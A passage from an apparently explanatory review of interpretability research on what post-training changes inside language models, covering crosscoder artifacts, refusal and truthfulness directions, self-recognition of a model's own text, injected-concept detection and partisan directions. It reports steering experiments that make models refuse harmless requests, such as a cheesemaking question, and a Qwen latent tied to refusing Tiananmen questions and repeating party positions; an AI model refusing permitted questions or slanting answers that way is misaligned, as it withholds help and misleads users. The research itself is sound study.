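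(0.4 − s)² + (0.8 − 2s)² = 5 · (0.4 − s)²

and the penalty adds 3μs. The total is smallest at s = 0.4 − 0.3μ, or at zero if this is negative. The same calculation gives 1 − 0.3μ for the post-trained direction. With μ = 1.5, the two lengths are 0 and 0.55, so the relative norm difference is 1 and the latent counts as chat-only. The base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

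The other flaw is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a concept shared by both models into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. If both models encode the concept along the same direction of length one, a shared latent active at strength α incurs a penalty of μ · α · (1 + 1). The two separate latents incur the same total, μ · α · (1 + 0) + μ · α · (0 + 1), and give the same reconstruction, so training does not favor the shared latent. In the Gemma crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

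### Latent scaling

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues went back to the activations. For each supposedly chat-only latent, they took its post-trained direction and calculated the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations. If the direction d has length one and y_i is the activation at token i, the best multiple is

β = Σ_i f_i · (d · y_i) / Σ_i f_i²

In the example, β is (1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.8) / (1 + 4) = 0.4 for the base model and (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) / (1 + 4) = 1 for the post-trained model. The scaling ratio ν = β_base / β_post is therefore 0.4, even though the base direction has length zero. A ratio near 0 means the latent explains almost nothing in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

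The same calculation can show which flaw is responsible. Running it on what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct gives an error ratio, which is high after complete shrinkage. Running it on the reconstruction gives a reconstruction ratio, which is high after latent decoupling. Minder and colleagues accept a chat-only latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The latent in the example fails because its error ratio is 0.4. If a base-only twin had captured the base model's share, the reconstruction ratio would be 0.4 instead, and the latent would pass. A latent can therefore count as chat-specific even though the base model contains a weaker version of the concept.

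The ratio also combines strength with frequency. When a concept is either present at full strength or absent, β equals that strength multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. A ratio of 0.4 could mean that the base model always represents the concept at 40% strength, or that it represents the concept at full strength on 40% of the tokens where the latent fires.

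### The BatchTopK crosscoder

Minder and colleagues propose BatchTopK, which removes the penalty. It keeps only the strongest latent activations in each batch of training texts, an average of k per token, and sets the rest to zero. Long directions are no longer penalized, so nothing pushes a weak base direction to zero. BatchTopK also discourages decoupled pairs, because a pair uses two of the limited number of activations where a shared latent would use one.

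With k = 100, the number of chat-only latents in Gemma fell from 3,176 to 134. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models and counted a latent as false if its scaling ratio exceeded 0.6:

| Model after training | Chat-only latents with L1 | False | Chat-only latents with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, assistant | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
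| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, assistant | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The medical and reasoning models started from already post-trained models, so their rows show what further specialization added. Neither BatchTopK crosscoder had a latent exclusive to the specialized model.

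For Gemma, 134 latents are about 0.2% of the dictionary, but this share depends on the cutoff. The same crosscoder contained 301 latents with scaling ratios below 0.2 and 2,035 below 0.6. Only five latents were base-only, so post-training apparently added far more than it removed, which seems to support the addition view. However, the post-trained Gemma generally has larger activations, which raises the relative norm difference of all latents and may account for part of the imbalance.

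Only some later papers have adopted the correction. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK because of these artifacts. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, still used the L1 penalty to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained two Qwen base models in both ways on the same data. Most latents were shared with the base model, but fine-tuning quickly introduced many specialized ones, whereas reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training. Both comparisons used the same penalty, so the difference is probably real. But fine-tuning may not have added more new concepts than reinforcement learning did, because complete shrinkage can also make a large change in an old concept's strength look like a new latent.

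Shi and colleagues also found a small set of latents that helped the models trained with reinforcement learning perform tasks outside their training. Amplifying these latents in the base model improved its performance too. The base model could evidently use them already, so it seems more accurate to say that training strengthened them than that it added them.

BatchTopK can also miss real changes, since it favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in only one. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports a test on ten models with known, narrow changes, such as one trained to give bad advice. BatchTopK crosscoders found a latent for the change in about half of them, while a variant that reserves space for differences between the activations found one in all ten. So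 134 is not an upper limit on what post-training added to Gemma, even at that layer.

### What the chat-specific latents respond to

The chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder are much easier to interpret than those from the original version. Minder and colleagues describe 15 of them, and five concern refusal. One fires on a question about how to build a bomb but not on a hostile remark about French people, while another does the reverse. A more general latent fires on both and on a question about whether sex should hurt. Another fires after the model has refused, even if the question was only where Paris is. Post-training therefore seems to separate the reasons for refusing from the act of refusing, whereas other research has focused on a single refusal direction.

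Minder and colleagues used steering to test whether the refusal latents affect behaviour. They added a latent's direction to the model's activations for a harmless question about making cheese. With the latent for harmful instructions, the model first refused, citing the complexity and risks of cheesemaking. With the latent for stereotypes, it first warned that generalizations about groups are harmful. In both cases it then began to explain the process.

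Another latent fires when users say something false, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Another responds to questions about personal experience, with an activation of 57 when the user asks the model when it was scared and 16 when the user asks when people are scared. Others respond to jokes, to missing information, to questions the model lacks the information to answer, or to requests for a summary, a rewrite or an answer of a certain length.

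None of the 15 latents corresponds to a character trait, such as warmth, or to a political leaning. They mostly represent situations that call for a particular response from an assistant, such as declining, correcting the user or explaining that it is an AI. This suggests that post-training adds ways of recognizing when the Assistant's habits apply, which is compatible with the selection view that the traits themselves come from pretraining. But these 15 were chosen from a larger set, and a trait could also change through small shifts in many shared latents. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. In Llama 3.1 8B, the persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination had cosine similarities of at most 0.38 with any of the crosscoder's 131,072 latents, so no single latent represented a whole trait.

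The latent for personal questions is also less clearly new than the refusal latents. Its reconstruction ratio is 0.43, among the highest of the 134, compared with 0.06 to 0.25 for the refusal latents. A base model trained on many interviews may well already represent questions about a speaker's feelings. The ratio isn't proof of this, because a latent can also correlate with other concepts that lie in partly overlapping directions.

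About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on chat template tokens. Some of this is expected, since the model learns the template during SFT, but these latents often carry information about the message. For instance, 68% of the joke latent's activations are on template tokens. The model seems to use these tokens to store a summary of what the user wants before it starts to answer.

### How much of the behaviour they explain

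Minder and colleagues used a patching experiment on 512 conversations to measure how much these latents matter. They took the base model's middle-layer activations, modified them, and passed them through the remaining layers of the post-trained model. They then computed the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the intact post-trained model.

Minder and colleagues measured the baseline gap between the two models using unmodified base activations. When they replaced the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation with its reconstruction of the post-trained one, using all latents, they closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the second to tenth tokens of each response. The two models differ most in these early tokens, which often determine whether an answer begins as a refusal, a greeting or a list.

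These percentages measure how well the whole dictionary describes the difference between the models at that layer. They don't measure the contribution of new concepts, because most of the latents are shared. The upper layers came from the post-trained model in every condition, so the gap excludes any changes post-training made to those layers.

A narrower test used the 3,176 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder with the highest relative norm difference. The top half closed 50% of the gap over the early tokens and the bottom half only 6%, so latents more specific to the post-trained model do matter more. But only 134 of the 1,588 latents in the top half were chat-only. A follow-up post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), reports that adding only latents with scaling ratios below 0.3 or 0.6 closed roughly 10% to 20% of the gap.

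Template tokens alone had a surprisingly large effect. When Minder and colleagues used the post-trained model's activations on these tokens and the base model's everywhere else, it worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 latents.

The crosscoder also missed a lot. Over full responses, the part of the post-trained activations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. The two effects overlap, so they need not add up to 100%. Dumas and colleagues got better results from a simpler method, an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the difference h_post − h_base. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, and a version with only 2,304 latents closed 82%. This makes it a better tool for describing what changed, but it is no better at showing whether a concept is new, because the activations also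 differ if post-training merely doubles the strength of an old concept.

### A new concept or an old one in a new place

A crosscoder can't distinguish a concept the model learned in post-training from an old one that now fires on different texts. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation of their work.

Suppose the base model has a direction for reluctance, which is active when a character in a novel declines an invitation. Post-training doesn't change the direction but makes it active on requests for bomb-making instructions too. A chat-only latent that fires only on these requests would reconstruct the activations well, because the direction is inactive on them in the base model. Latent scaling wouldn't reveal that the base model already had the direction, because β depends only on tokens where the latent fires. The scaling ratio would be close to 0, as it would be for a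 concept that post-training had created.

There is some evidence that this happens. Among the 109 pairs of nearly parallel latents in the L1 crosscoder, about 60% fired mainly in different contexts, and some of these almost never fired together. Minder and colleagues conclude that the two models sometimes encode a concept in the same way but use it differently. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had a cosine above 0.9 with any shared or base-only latent. This makes it less likely that the 134 exactly reuse old directions, but they could still be partly rotated versions of old directions or combinations of several.

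Post-training seems to rotate existing features much more often than it adds new ones. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% of the 62,373 shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 between their base-model and chat-model directions, and the other 24,000 or so had a lower one. Some of these differences may be noise, particularly in latents that rarely fire. Still, counting only chat-only latents would miss most of the change in the geometry.

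Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, do account for rotation, sorting latents by both the relative length of the two directions and the angle between them. They compare six methods of training on preferences. In two of their three model families, DPO mainly rotated shared latents. ORPO, which combines preference training with SFT, weakened them instead. But the models they call base models had already been post-trained, so the results describe further adjustments to an assistant, not the step from base model to assistant. ORPO also cut the Llama model's score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12, so its weakened latents may reflect damage to the model more than a change of preferences.

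The choice of layer also matters. Minder and colleagues examined only the middle of each model's network. Dumas and colleagues progressively replaced the layers of the base Gemma with those of the post-trained version and asked the hybrid who had trained it. It first identified itself as ChatGPT from OpenAI, and as Google's Gemma only after the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25 of 26. Dumas and colleagues suggest that the post-trained model's earlier layers represent only that the speaker is a chatbot, and that the base model's remaining layers turn this into the chatbot best known from its training data. If so, the more specific identity is represented in later layers, which a crosscoder at layer 13 doesn't examine.

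### Political latents in models from different developers

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* found several latents with political subjects, whereas Minder and colleagues describe none. The study compared models with different architectures, which is possible because a crosscoder has separate weights for each model. It compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek built on a Qwen3 model. Each pair had one model from an American company and one from a Chinese company.

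To search specifically for differences between the models, the researchers divided the crosscoder's dictionary into a shared part and an exclusive part for each model. They fixed each exclusive latent's direction for the other model at zero. In synthetic data, this variant found more of the true differences than a standard crosscoder, but it also produced more false alarms. Because the design forces these latents to be exclusive, a latent's place in an exclusive part is not evidence that only one model has the representation.

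The researchers therefore tested separately whether latents were exclusive to one model. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered each model with its version of the direction. Another language model then rated how similar the effects were. A score of 5 meant that the translated direction didn't reproduce the original effect at all.

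One latent exclusive to Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Positive steering produced text resembling propaganda, and negative steering produced a more truthful answer. Narrower latents covered the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong and the accusation that China draws other countries into debt. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. Positive steering turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority, but negative steering had no clear effect.

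Both main latents scored 5 for exclusivity, and across 30 prompts each had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. They also seem specific to their countries. When the researchers steered the models on questions about other nations, Qwen began to write about the Chinese Communist Party and Llama about American superiority. The Chinese latent appeared in all five training runs and the American one in four, while the narrower Chinese latents appeared in only two or three. Most of the other supposedly exclusive latents were not connected to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

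The claim of exclusivity is only that Qwen has a direction for adopting the Chinese Communist Party's position on Taiwan, and that this direction has no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still contain accurate information about what that position is.

These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of post-training. All four models had already been post-trained, and the models in each pair also differed in pretraining data, architecture and developer. Qwen could have learned to repeat official positions from Chinese web pages during pretraining, from example answers during post-training, or from both. Finding a similar latent in the DeepSeek model doesn't show which, because that model comes from the Qwen3 family and may have inherited the latent. The researchers make no claim about where the latents originated.

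A direct test would compare Qwen3-8B with its own base model. But in preliminary experiments with base and fine-tuned models, the researchers found "mirror features", the near-duplicate exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described. The researchers leave the cause of these features to future work.

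## Refusal and self-recognition: directions that post-training changes

Researchers can make a simpler comparison than a crosscoder does by choosing a single concept in advance. They derive the concept's direction separately in the base model and the post-trained model, measure the angle between the two directions, and steer each model with the other's direction. If the base model's direction still steers the post-trained model, post-training has preserved both the direction and its influence on the output.

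### Truthfulness transfers, refusal mostly does not

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the truthfulness and refusal directions in base and post-trained models. For truthfulness, they used simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. They calculated the direction by subtracting the mean activation for false statements from the mean for true ones. The base and post-trained truthfulness directions had a high cosine similarity.

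They then used t as a probe that estimates the probability that a statement is true as σ(t · h). They derived t from five collections of statements and tested it on a sixth. On the post-trained Llama's activations, the base model's probe ranged from 2.3 percentage points less accurate to 3.8 points more accurate than the probe derived from the post-trained model.

The direction also kept its effect. Du and colleagues had the models label statements TRUE or FALSE, and took P to be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. For a false statement, the effect of adding t is

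(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

A value of 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch to TRUE. For example, if P rises from −0.8 to 0.7, the effect is 1.5/1.8, or 0.83. Across the six collections, the post-trained Llama's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88, and the base model's direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90. Mistral 7B gave similar results.

To find a refusal direction, Du and colleagues subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and token position and kept the most effective candidate. In Llama, the base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the directions from the post-trained models. They then added the directions to the activations on 100 harmless instructions and counted the responses that began with phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry".

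| Post-trained model | Refusals without steering | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 75% | 9% |

The base Llama's direction raised refusals in the base model from 1% to 59%. It worked even better in the SFT model but barely worked in the Instruct model. Du and colleagues suggest that SFT leaves a model prone to refuse and that DPO reduces this tendency. However, the SFT model comes from the Tulu 3 project and the Instruct model from Meta, so any difference between the two training recipes could explain the gap. The SFT model's own direction produced 98% refusals in the Instruct model, which suggests that the two recipes produced similar directions.

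### Refusal before post-training

Base models also refuse some harmful requests. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models on 100 harmful requests. The models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their post-trained versions. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports rates of 15% to 48% for other base models. It also identifies a circuit in each model that contains less than 1% of the parameters. In a test on unseen examples, these circuits refused every harmful request.

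Kissane and colleagues also steered in the opposite direction from Du and colleagues, using the same Gemma and Qwen models. When they added each post-trained model's refusal direction to its base model, the base model refused far more often, including on harmless requests. They concluded that post-training strengthens a mechanism these base models already have.

The two results are compatible. Suppose two numbers describe a model's activations, and a base model refuses in proportion to the first, while a post-trained model refuses in proportion to the second plus a tenth of the first. The base direction is (1, 0) and the post-trained direction is (0.28, 0.96). Adding the post-trained direction to the base model raises refusal by 0.28, or by 1.12 at four times the strength. Adding the base direction to the post-trained model raises refusal by only 0.1, compared with 0.99 for that model's own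 direction. In this example, the post-trained direction works in the base model because it includes some of the base direction, but the base direction alone has little effect after post-training. Steering strength also matters. Kissane and colleagues tuned it, whereas Du and colleagues added each direction at its original length, so a larger multiple of the base direction might have worked better.

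Some refusals in base models may come from chatbot transcripts in their pretraining data. To examine this, Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and steering with its own refusal direction often made it say that it didn't understand or couldn't help. The refusal direction from the post-trained model also transferred less cleanly. These differences are consistent with newer base models learning about AI assistants in pretraining, although LLaMA 1 is also less capable.

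### What a refusal direction measures

A low cosine could also arise because the researchers measured different things in the two models. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that post-trained models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations cluster by whether the instruction is harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers, they cluster by whether the model will refuse.

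Zhao and colleagues confirmed the distinction by asking the models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, but steering along the refusal direction usually did not, even though it makes a model refuse the request itself.

This matters for the Llama result. Du and colleagues took the Instruct model's direction from the last token of the prompt, but they took the base model's from the fourth-to-last token. The base model's prompt ended with a line break and the label "Assistant:", so the fourth-to-last token was probably the last word of the instruction. They may therefore have compared a harmfulness direction in the base model with a refusal direction in the post-trained one. For Gemma and Qwen, both directions came from the last token and the same layer, and the base direction still transferred poorly, so the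 choice of token can't explain those results. The truthfulness comparison also used the same layer and position in both models.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) report in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* that several distinct directions produce the same rate of refusal but in different styles. A method that keeps only the most effective direction in each model could therefore select different directions in two models, even if both models contain all of them.

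Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, provide a more controlled comparison because they post-trained the models themselves. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, which also trains on rejected answers. In all three families, every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from SFT with reasoning. Directions recomputed from random subsets of the prompts mostly had cosines above 0.9 with each other, so sampling noise is an unlikely cause of these differences.

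If post-training only strengthened a direction that the base model already used, the three methods should have ended with nearly the same direction. The comparison is imperfect because ORPO used about 11,000 prompts and the other methods used 20,000. The reasoning versions of Gemma and Qwen also write an assessment before they answer, so their refusals begin later. Still, the result is hard to explain by the choice of prompts alone, and it makes refusal one of the clearer cases of a direction that post-training changes.

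### Text that the model writes itself

A language model is pretrained on text others wrote, but when it is used after post-training, it mostly continues its own answer. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) investigated whether post-trained models represent their own text differently from text by others.

They measured uncertainty in nats, as the entropy of the next-token probabilities, H = −Σ p · log p. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69. The surprise of a token is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it beforehand, so a token with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.3.

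Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own answers and 1.74 on web text. Much of this gap could come from the difference between chat and web pages, so G. and Lindsey had five post-trained models answer the same 20 questions and read each other's answers. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. The base version of Llama had almost the same entropy on the post-trained Llama's answers as on the other models' answers.

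They tracked eight features at layer 21 of 80, including the entropy of the next token, the surprise of the token just read, running averages of such quantities, and the excess of surprise over entropy. For each feature, they grouped the activations into bins by the feature's value and averaged each bin. These averages, called centroids, formed a curve ordered from low to high values. To compare two settings, they subtracted each curve's mean, took the cosine between centroids with the same feature value, and averaged the cosines over the bins.

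The cosines compare each feature's direction with its direction when the base model reads web text. When the post-trained model read the same text, the cosines were between 0.33 and 0.74 for every feature except the entropy of the incoming token, where it was 0.07. When the post-trained model read its own answers, all eight cosines were negative, from −0.06 to −0.38. Post-training thus left most of these directions fairly close to the base model's on web text, but the post-trained model used different directions when reading its own answers.

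Cosines can't show whether the curve has also changed shape, so G. and Lindsey used linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) as well. Let K_ij be the dot product of centroids i and j in one setting, and L_ij the dot product of the corresponding centroids in the other. Then

CKA = Σ K_ij · L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

CKA compares the pattern of distances and angles among the centroids in each setting and ignores overall orientation. For example, if three centroids lie at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0) in one setting and at (0, −1), (0, 0) and (0, 1) in the other, the outer centroids have a cosine of 0 with their counterparts, but CKA is 1. If the centroids in the second setting instead lie at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−1, 0), the cosine is −1 and CKA is still 1.

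For the model's own answers, CKA with the base model was at least 0.79 for six of the eight features. The exceptions were the entropy of the incoming token (0.16) and the surprise of the previous token (0.23). G. and Lindsey conclude that the model's own text mostly rotates the curves without reshaping them. The main text of their paper reports lower CKA values (0.2 to 0.5) and cosines near zero across all 80 layers, so it is better established that the curves rotate than that their shape is preserved. High CKA values are also easy to obtain for ordered curves, since any two straight, evenly spaced curves score 1 even if they represent unrelated quantities.

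The comparison with the base model changed the weights, the format and the author of the text at once. G. and Lindsey therefore ran a control using only the post-trained Llama, which read two sets of conversations in the same chat format. Llama had written the assistant's turns in one set, and a small Qwen model had written them in the other. The representations of the two sets were nearly as far apart as those in the base-model comparison. This suggests that authorship was the main factor, although the small model's answers may also have differed in quality.

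Only some of these representations influence what the model writes. Steering over a range of 0.93 nats along the curve for next-token entropy changed the actual entropy in chats by only 0.04 nats. Steering along the curve for surprise changed the actual entropy by roughly the full range of the bins. A model therefore becomes more certain of what comes next when it reads less surprising text, and its own text is usually less surprising to it.

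### Detecting an injected concept

Post-training also changes a model's answers about its own activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies a test in which researchers add the direction for a word, such as "bread", to the model's activations and ask whether it detects an injected thought. They tell the model in the prompt that half of the trials include an injection. A model that always answers yes would have a perfect detection rate, so the useful measure is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate.

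The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect something in about 40% of trials, whether or not a concept had been injected. The post-trained version detected 39% of injections at the standard strength and raised no false alarms. For OLMo-3.1-32B, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate was −11.5 percentage points after SFT, meaning the model claimed an injection more often when there was none, and +9.8 after DPO. DPO was the first stage after which the model could distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one, though it both detected the injection and named the right concept in only 3.5% of trials with an injection.

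To find out why DPO had this effect, the researchers trained the SFT model further on 5,000 pairs of better and worse answers. DPO gave a difference of +14.4 points, while SFT on only the better answers gave −13.5. Reversing the pairs gave −21.8. Another method that contrasts good and bad answers worked as well as DPO, and DPO applied directly to the base model gave +8.4. The training data did not need to cover any particular subject, so the ability seems to come from learning to prefer one answer over another rather than from examples about injected thoughts.

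In Gemma, the researchers traced detection to latents they call gates, which promote the answer "no" by default. An injection activates many earlier latents, which suppress the gates. Returning the gates to their normal activity during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The main gate responds to injections much more weakly in the base model, where two others lack the characteristic response entirely. These differences are better evidence of a new mechanism than the base model's failure to detect injections, which might only reflect trouble following the instructions. But the researchers did not determine how post-training produced the gates, and the main gate's weak response in the base model could mean that a precursor formed during pretraining.

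### Changed context or changed model

Refusing a request, continuing one's own answer and reporting an injected thought all depend on the model's position in the conversation. The truth of a statement about Paris doesn't depend on who is speaking. Because post-training usually trains only the Assistant's turns, it plausibly has the most effect on representations of what the Assistant is doing. Evidence from different training stages partly supports this account. In OLMo-3 32B, G. and Lindsey found that SFT lowered the model's entropy on its own text, relative to text by other models, only in the Assistant's turn. After DPO, the effect also appeared in the user's turn and without a chat template. In the related model that Nguyen tested, the bias in predicted coin flips also appeared at the DPO stage.

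A defender of the selection view could reply that the concepts predate post-training and only the context has changed. The post-trained model is now in the Assistant's position, and it represents things as any character in that position would. Context can have large effects without any change to the weights. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on the post-trained Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. They then replayed a conversation about the model's consciousness. By the end, the probe scored non-factual answers to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" above factual ones, while the answers to general questions kept their usual order. A direction computed from the reversed questions alone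 would have had a negative cosine with the original direction, like the cosines for self-written text.

The conversation had this effect even though another model wrote it, so the reversal did not require the model to recognize its own words. A story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be adopting a role that the conversation suggests, which is close to what the defender proposes.

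The reply works best for the geometry of self-written text. The control by G. and Lindsey shows that changing the author is enough to separate the representations within one model. They did not measure these curves while a base model read its own output, so the same separation might exist before post-training. Part of the mechanism clearly comes from the base model, since entropy rises by a similar proportion in base and post-trained models when a token is more surprising than expected. The difference is that in the chat format, entropy also falls after tokens that are exactly as surprising as expected.

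Context alone doesn't explain the differences in behaviour. The base Llama was given the same answers in the same format and showed no preference for the Llama text. The base versions of Gemma and OLMo were asked the same question about injected thoughts, in a plain dialogue format, and couldn't answer it reliably. With Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, the refusal direction from a base model in a similar chat format had little effect on the post-trained model. In all these cases, post-training changed how the network responds to the context, even if it did so by connecting older concepts in a new way. The gates in Gemma and the refusal latents that crosscoders found are the best candidates for something more than new connections between older concepts.

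The contrast between concepts and conduct is only partial, however. Du and colleagues also copied activations between the base and post-trained models while the models judged simple facts. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but those from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Post-training had kept the old representations of facts usable but added others that the base model could not use.

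## The view that political leanings stay inside the model but stop shaping its answers

A base model that completes a sentence about abortion often takes a side, while its post-trained version tends to list arguments for and against. Post-training may have erased the model's distinction between left and right. According to the disconnection view, it instead leaves the political structure from pretraining in the activations but stops it from influencing the text. The model's neutrality would then be fragile, because restoring that influence would bring partisan text back.

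The most direct evidence for this view comes from *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), which compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The comparison uses a single direction that separates Republican from Democratic text.

### A direction for left and right

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for political directions in three post-trained models. They prompted each model to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all members of the 2019–2021 Congress, and recorded the output of every attention head just before the statement began. For each head, they trained a linear probe to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score. This score, which is based on voting records, runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

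In Llama 2 7B, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the true scores of politicians outside its training set. A nonlinear probe did no better, and probes trained on shuffled scores reached only about 0.15. Because the prompts named the politicians, the probes might have relied on memorized facts about them. But the probes' predictions for 400 news outlets also correlated with ratings of each outlet's slant, at 0.72 to 0.80.

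Kim and colleagues then had the models write short essays on nine issues, such as immigration and gun control, and steered them as they wrote. Pushing the most predictive heads in the conservative direction made the essays more conservative. The correlation between the strength of the push and the rated slant was 0.61 in Llama and just under 0.4 in the other two models. Interventions from the middle layers onward had almost no effect, so a failure to steer at one place in a network doesn't show that the direction is unused elsewhere.

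Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B. Tam trained a probe at each of the 32 layers to predict the author's party and measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic one. The AUC was close to the chance level of 0.5 in the first layers and above 0.92 from layer 14 on. At layer 18 it was 0.935 in cross-validation, and the two parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart.

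Subtracting the mean activation on Democratic tweets from the mean on Republican ones, the method used for persona vectors, gave an AUC of only 0.715. Tam concludes that the model represents partisanship along several dimensions. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, also warn that a single political axis can confound different concepts.

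But the gap between the two methods could also arise with a single dimension. Suppose the parties differ by 1 on each of two numbers, and the standard deviation within each party is 0.5 for the first number and 5 for the second. The difference of means weights both numbers equally and gives an AUC of about 0.61. A trained probe gives the second number almost no weight and reaches about 0.92. Trained probes therefore tend to use directions along which the training activations vary little for other reasons. Activations from another model may vary much more along the same direction, which affects any comparison with the base model.

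### Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training

Tam wrote 84 unfinished sentences about political issues, history, science and everyday matters, such as "Medicare for All would" and "The best way to cook a steak is". Tam gave each sentence to both versions of the model and projected the layer 18 activation h onto the partisan direction w, which gives the score s = w · h. A positive score is on the Republican side.

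| Measure | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest score | −0.500 and 1.253 | −0.011 and 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Distinct SAE latents active over all prompts | 706 | 244 |
| Five policy latents | Active on a few prompts | Never active |

The texts changed too. The base model scored highest on a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and completed it in the foundation's voice. It scored lowest on a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union, which it completed as a member would. The post-trained model described both organizations from the outside and listed their positions. On the steak prompt, the two models gave similar advice and had nearly the same score.

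The Heritage Foundation prompt alone accounts for more than a quarter of the variance in the base model's scores. Without it, the standard deviation would still be about 0.20, so one outlier doesn't explain the compression.

A more serious problem is that Tam trained the probe on the post-trained model, so it probably points along a direction in which that model's activations vary unusually little. Some of the base model's wider spread could therefore be unrelated to politics. The size of the scores also suggests this, since the base model's highest score is about 12 standard deviations above the average for Republican tweets (mean 0.080, standard deviation 0.097). Tam warns that base scores have no partisan meaning by themselves, and that measuring partisanship in the base model would require a probe trained on its own activations.

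The prompt format may have contributed too. The post-trained model's replies read like chat answers. Given "Medicare for All would", it started a new sentence, "Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform", instead of continuing the one in the prompt. If Tam used the chat template for this model only, its last token before the reply was the same marker on every prompt, while the base model's last token varied between words such as "would", "for" and "are". Activations at identical tokens are likely to be more similar whatever the subject, which could reduce both the range of scores and the number of distinct latents.

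To see which concepts make up the scores, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents on the layer 18 activations for the tweets, keeping only the 64 strongest latents on each input. Among the latents that best predicted party, Tam identified five with recognizable political content by reading the 30 tweets that activated each most strongly. The five concern attacks on the Biden administration, progressive legislation, Republican opposition, crime and inflation, and advocacy on abortion and guns.

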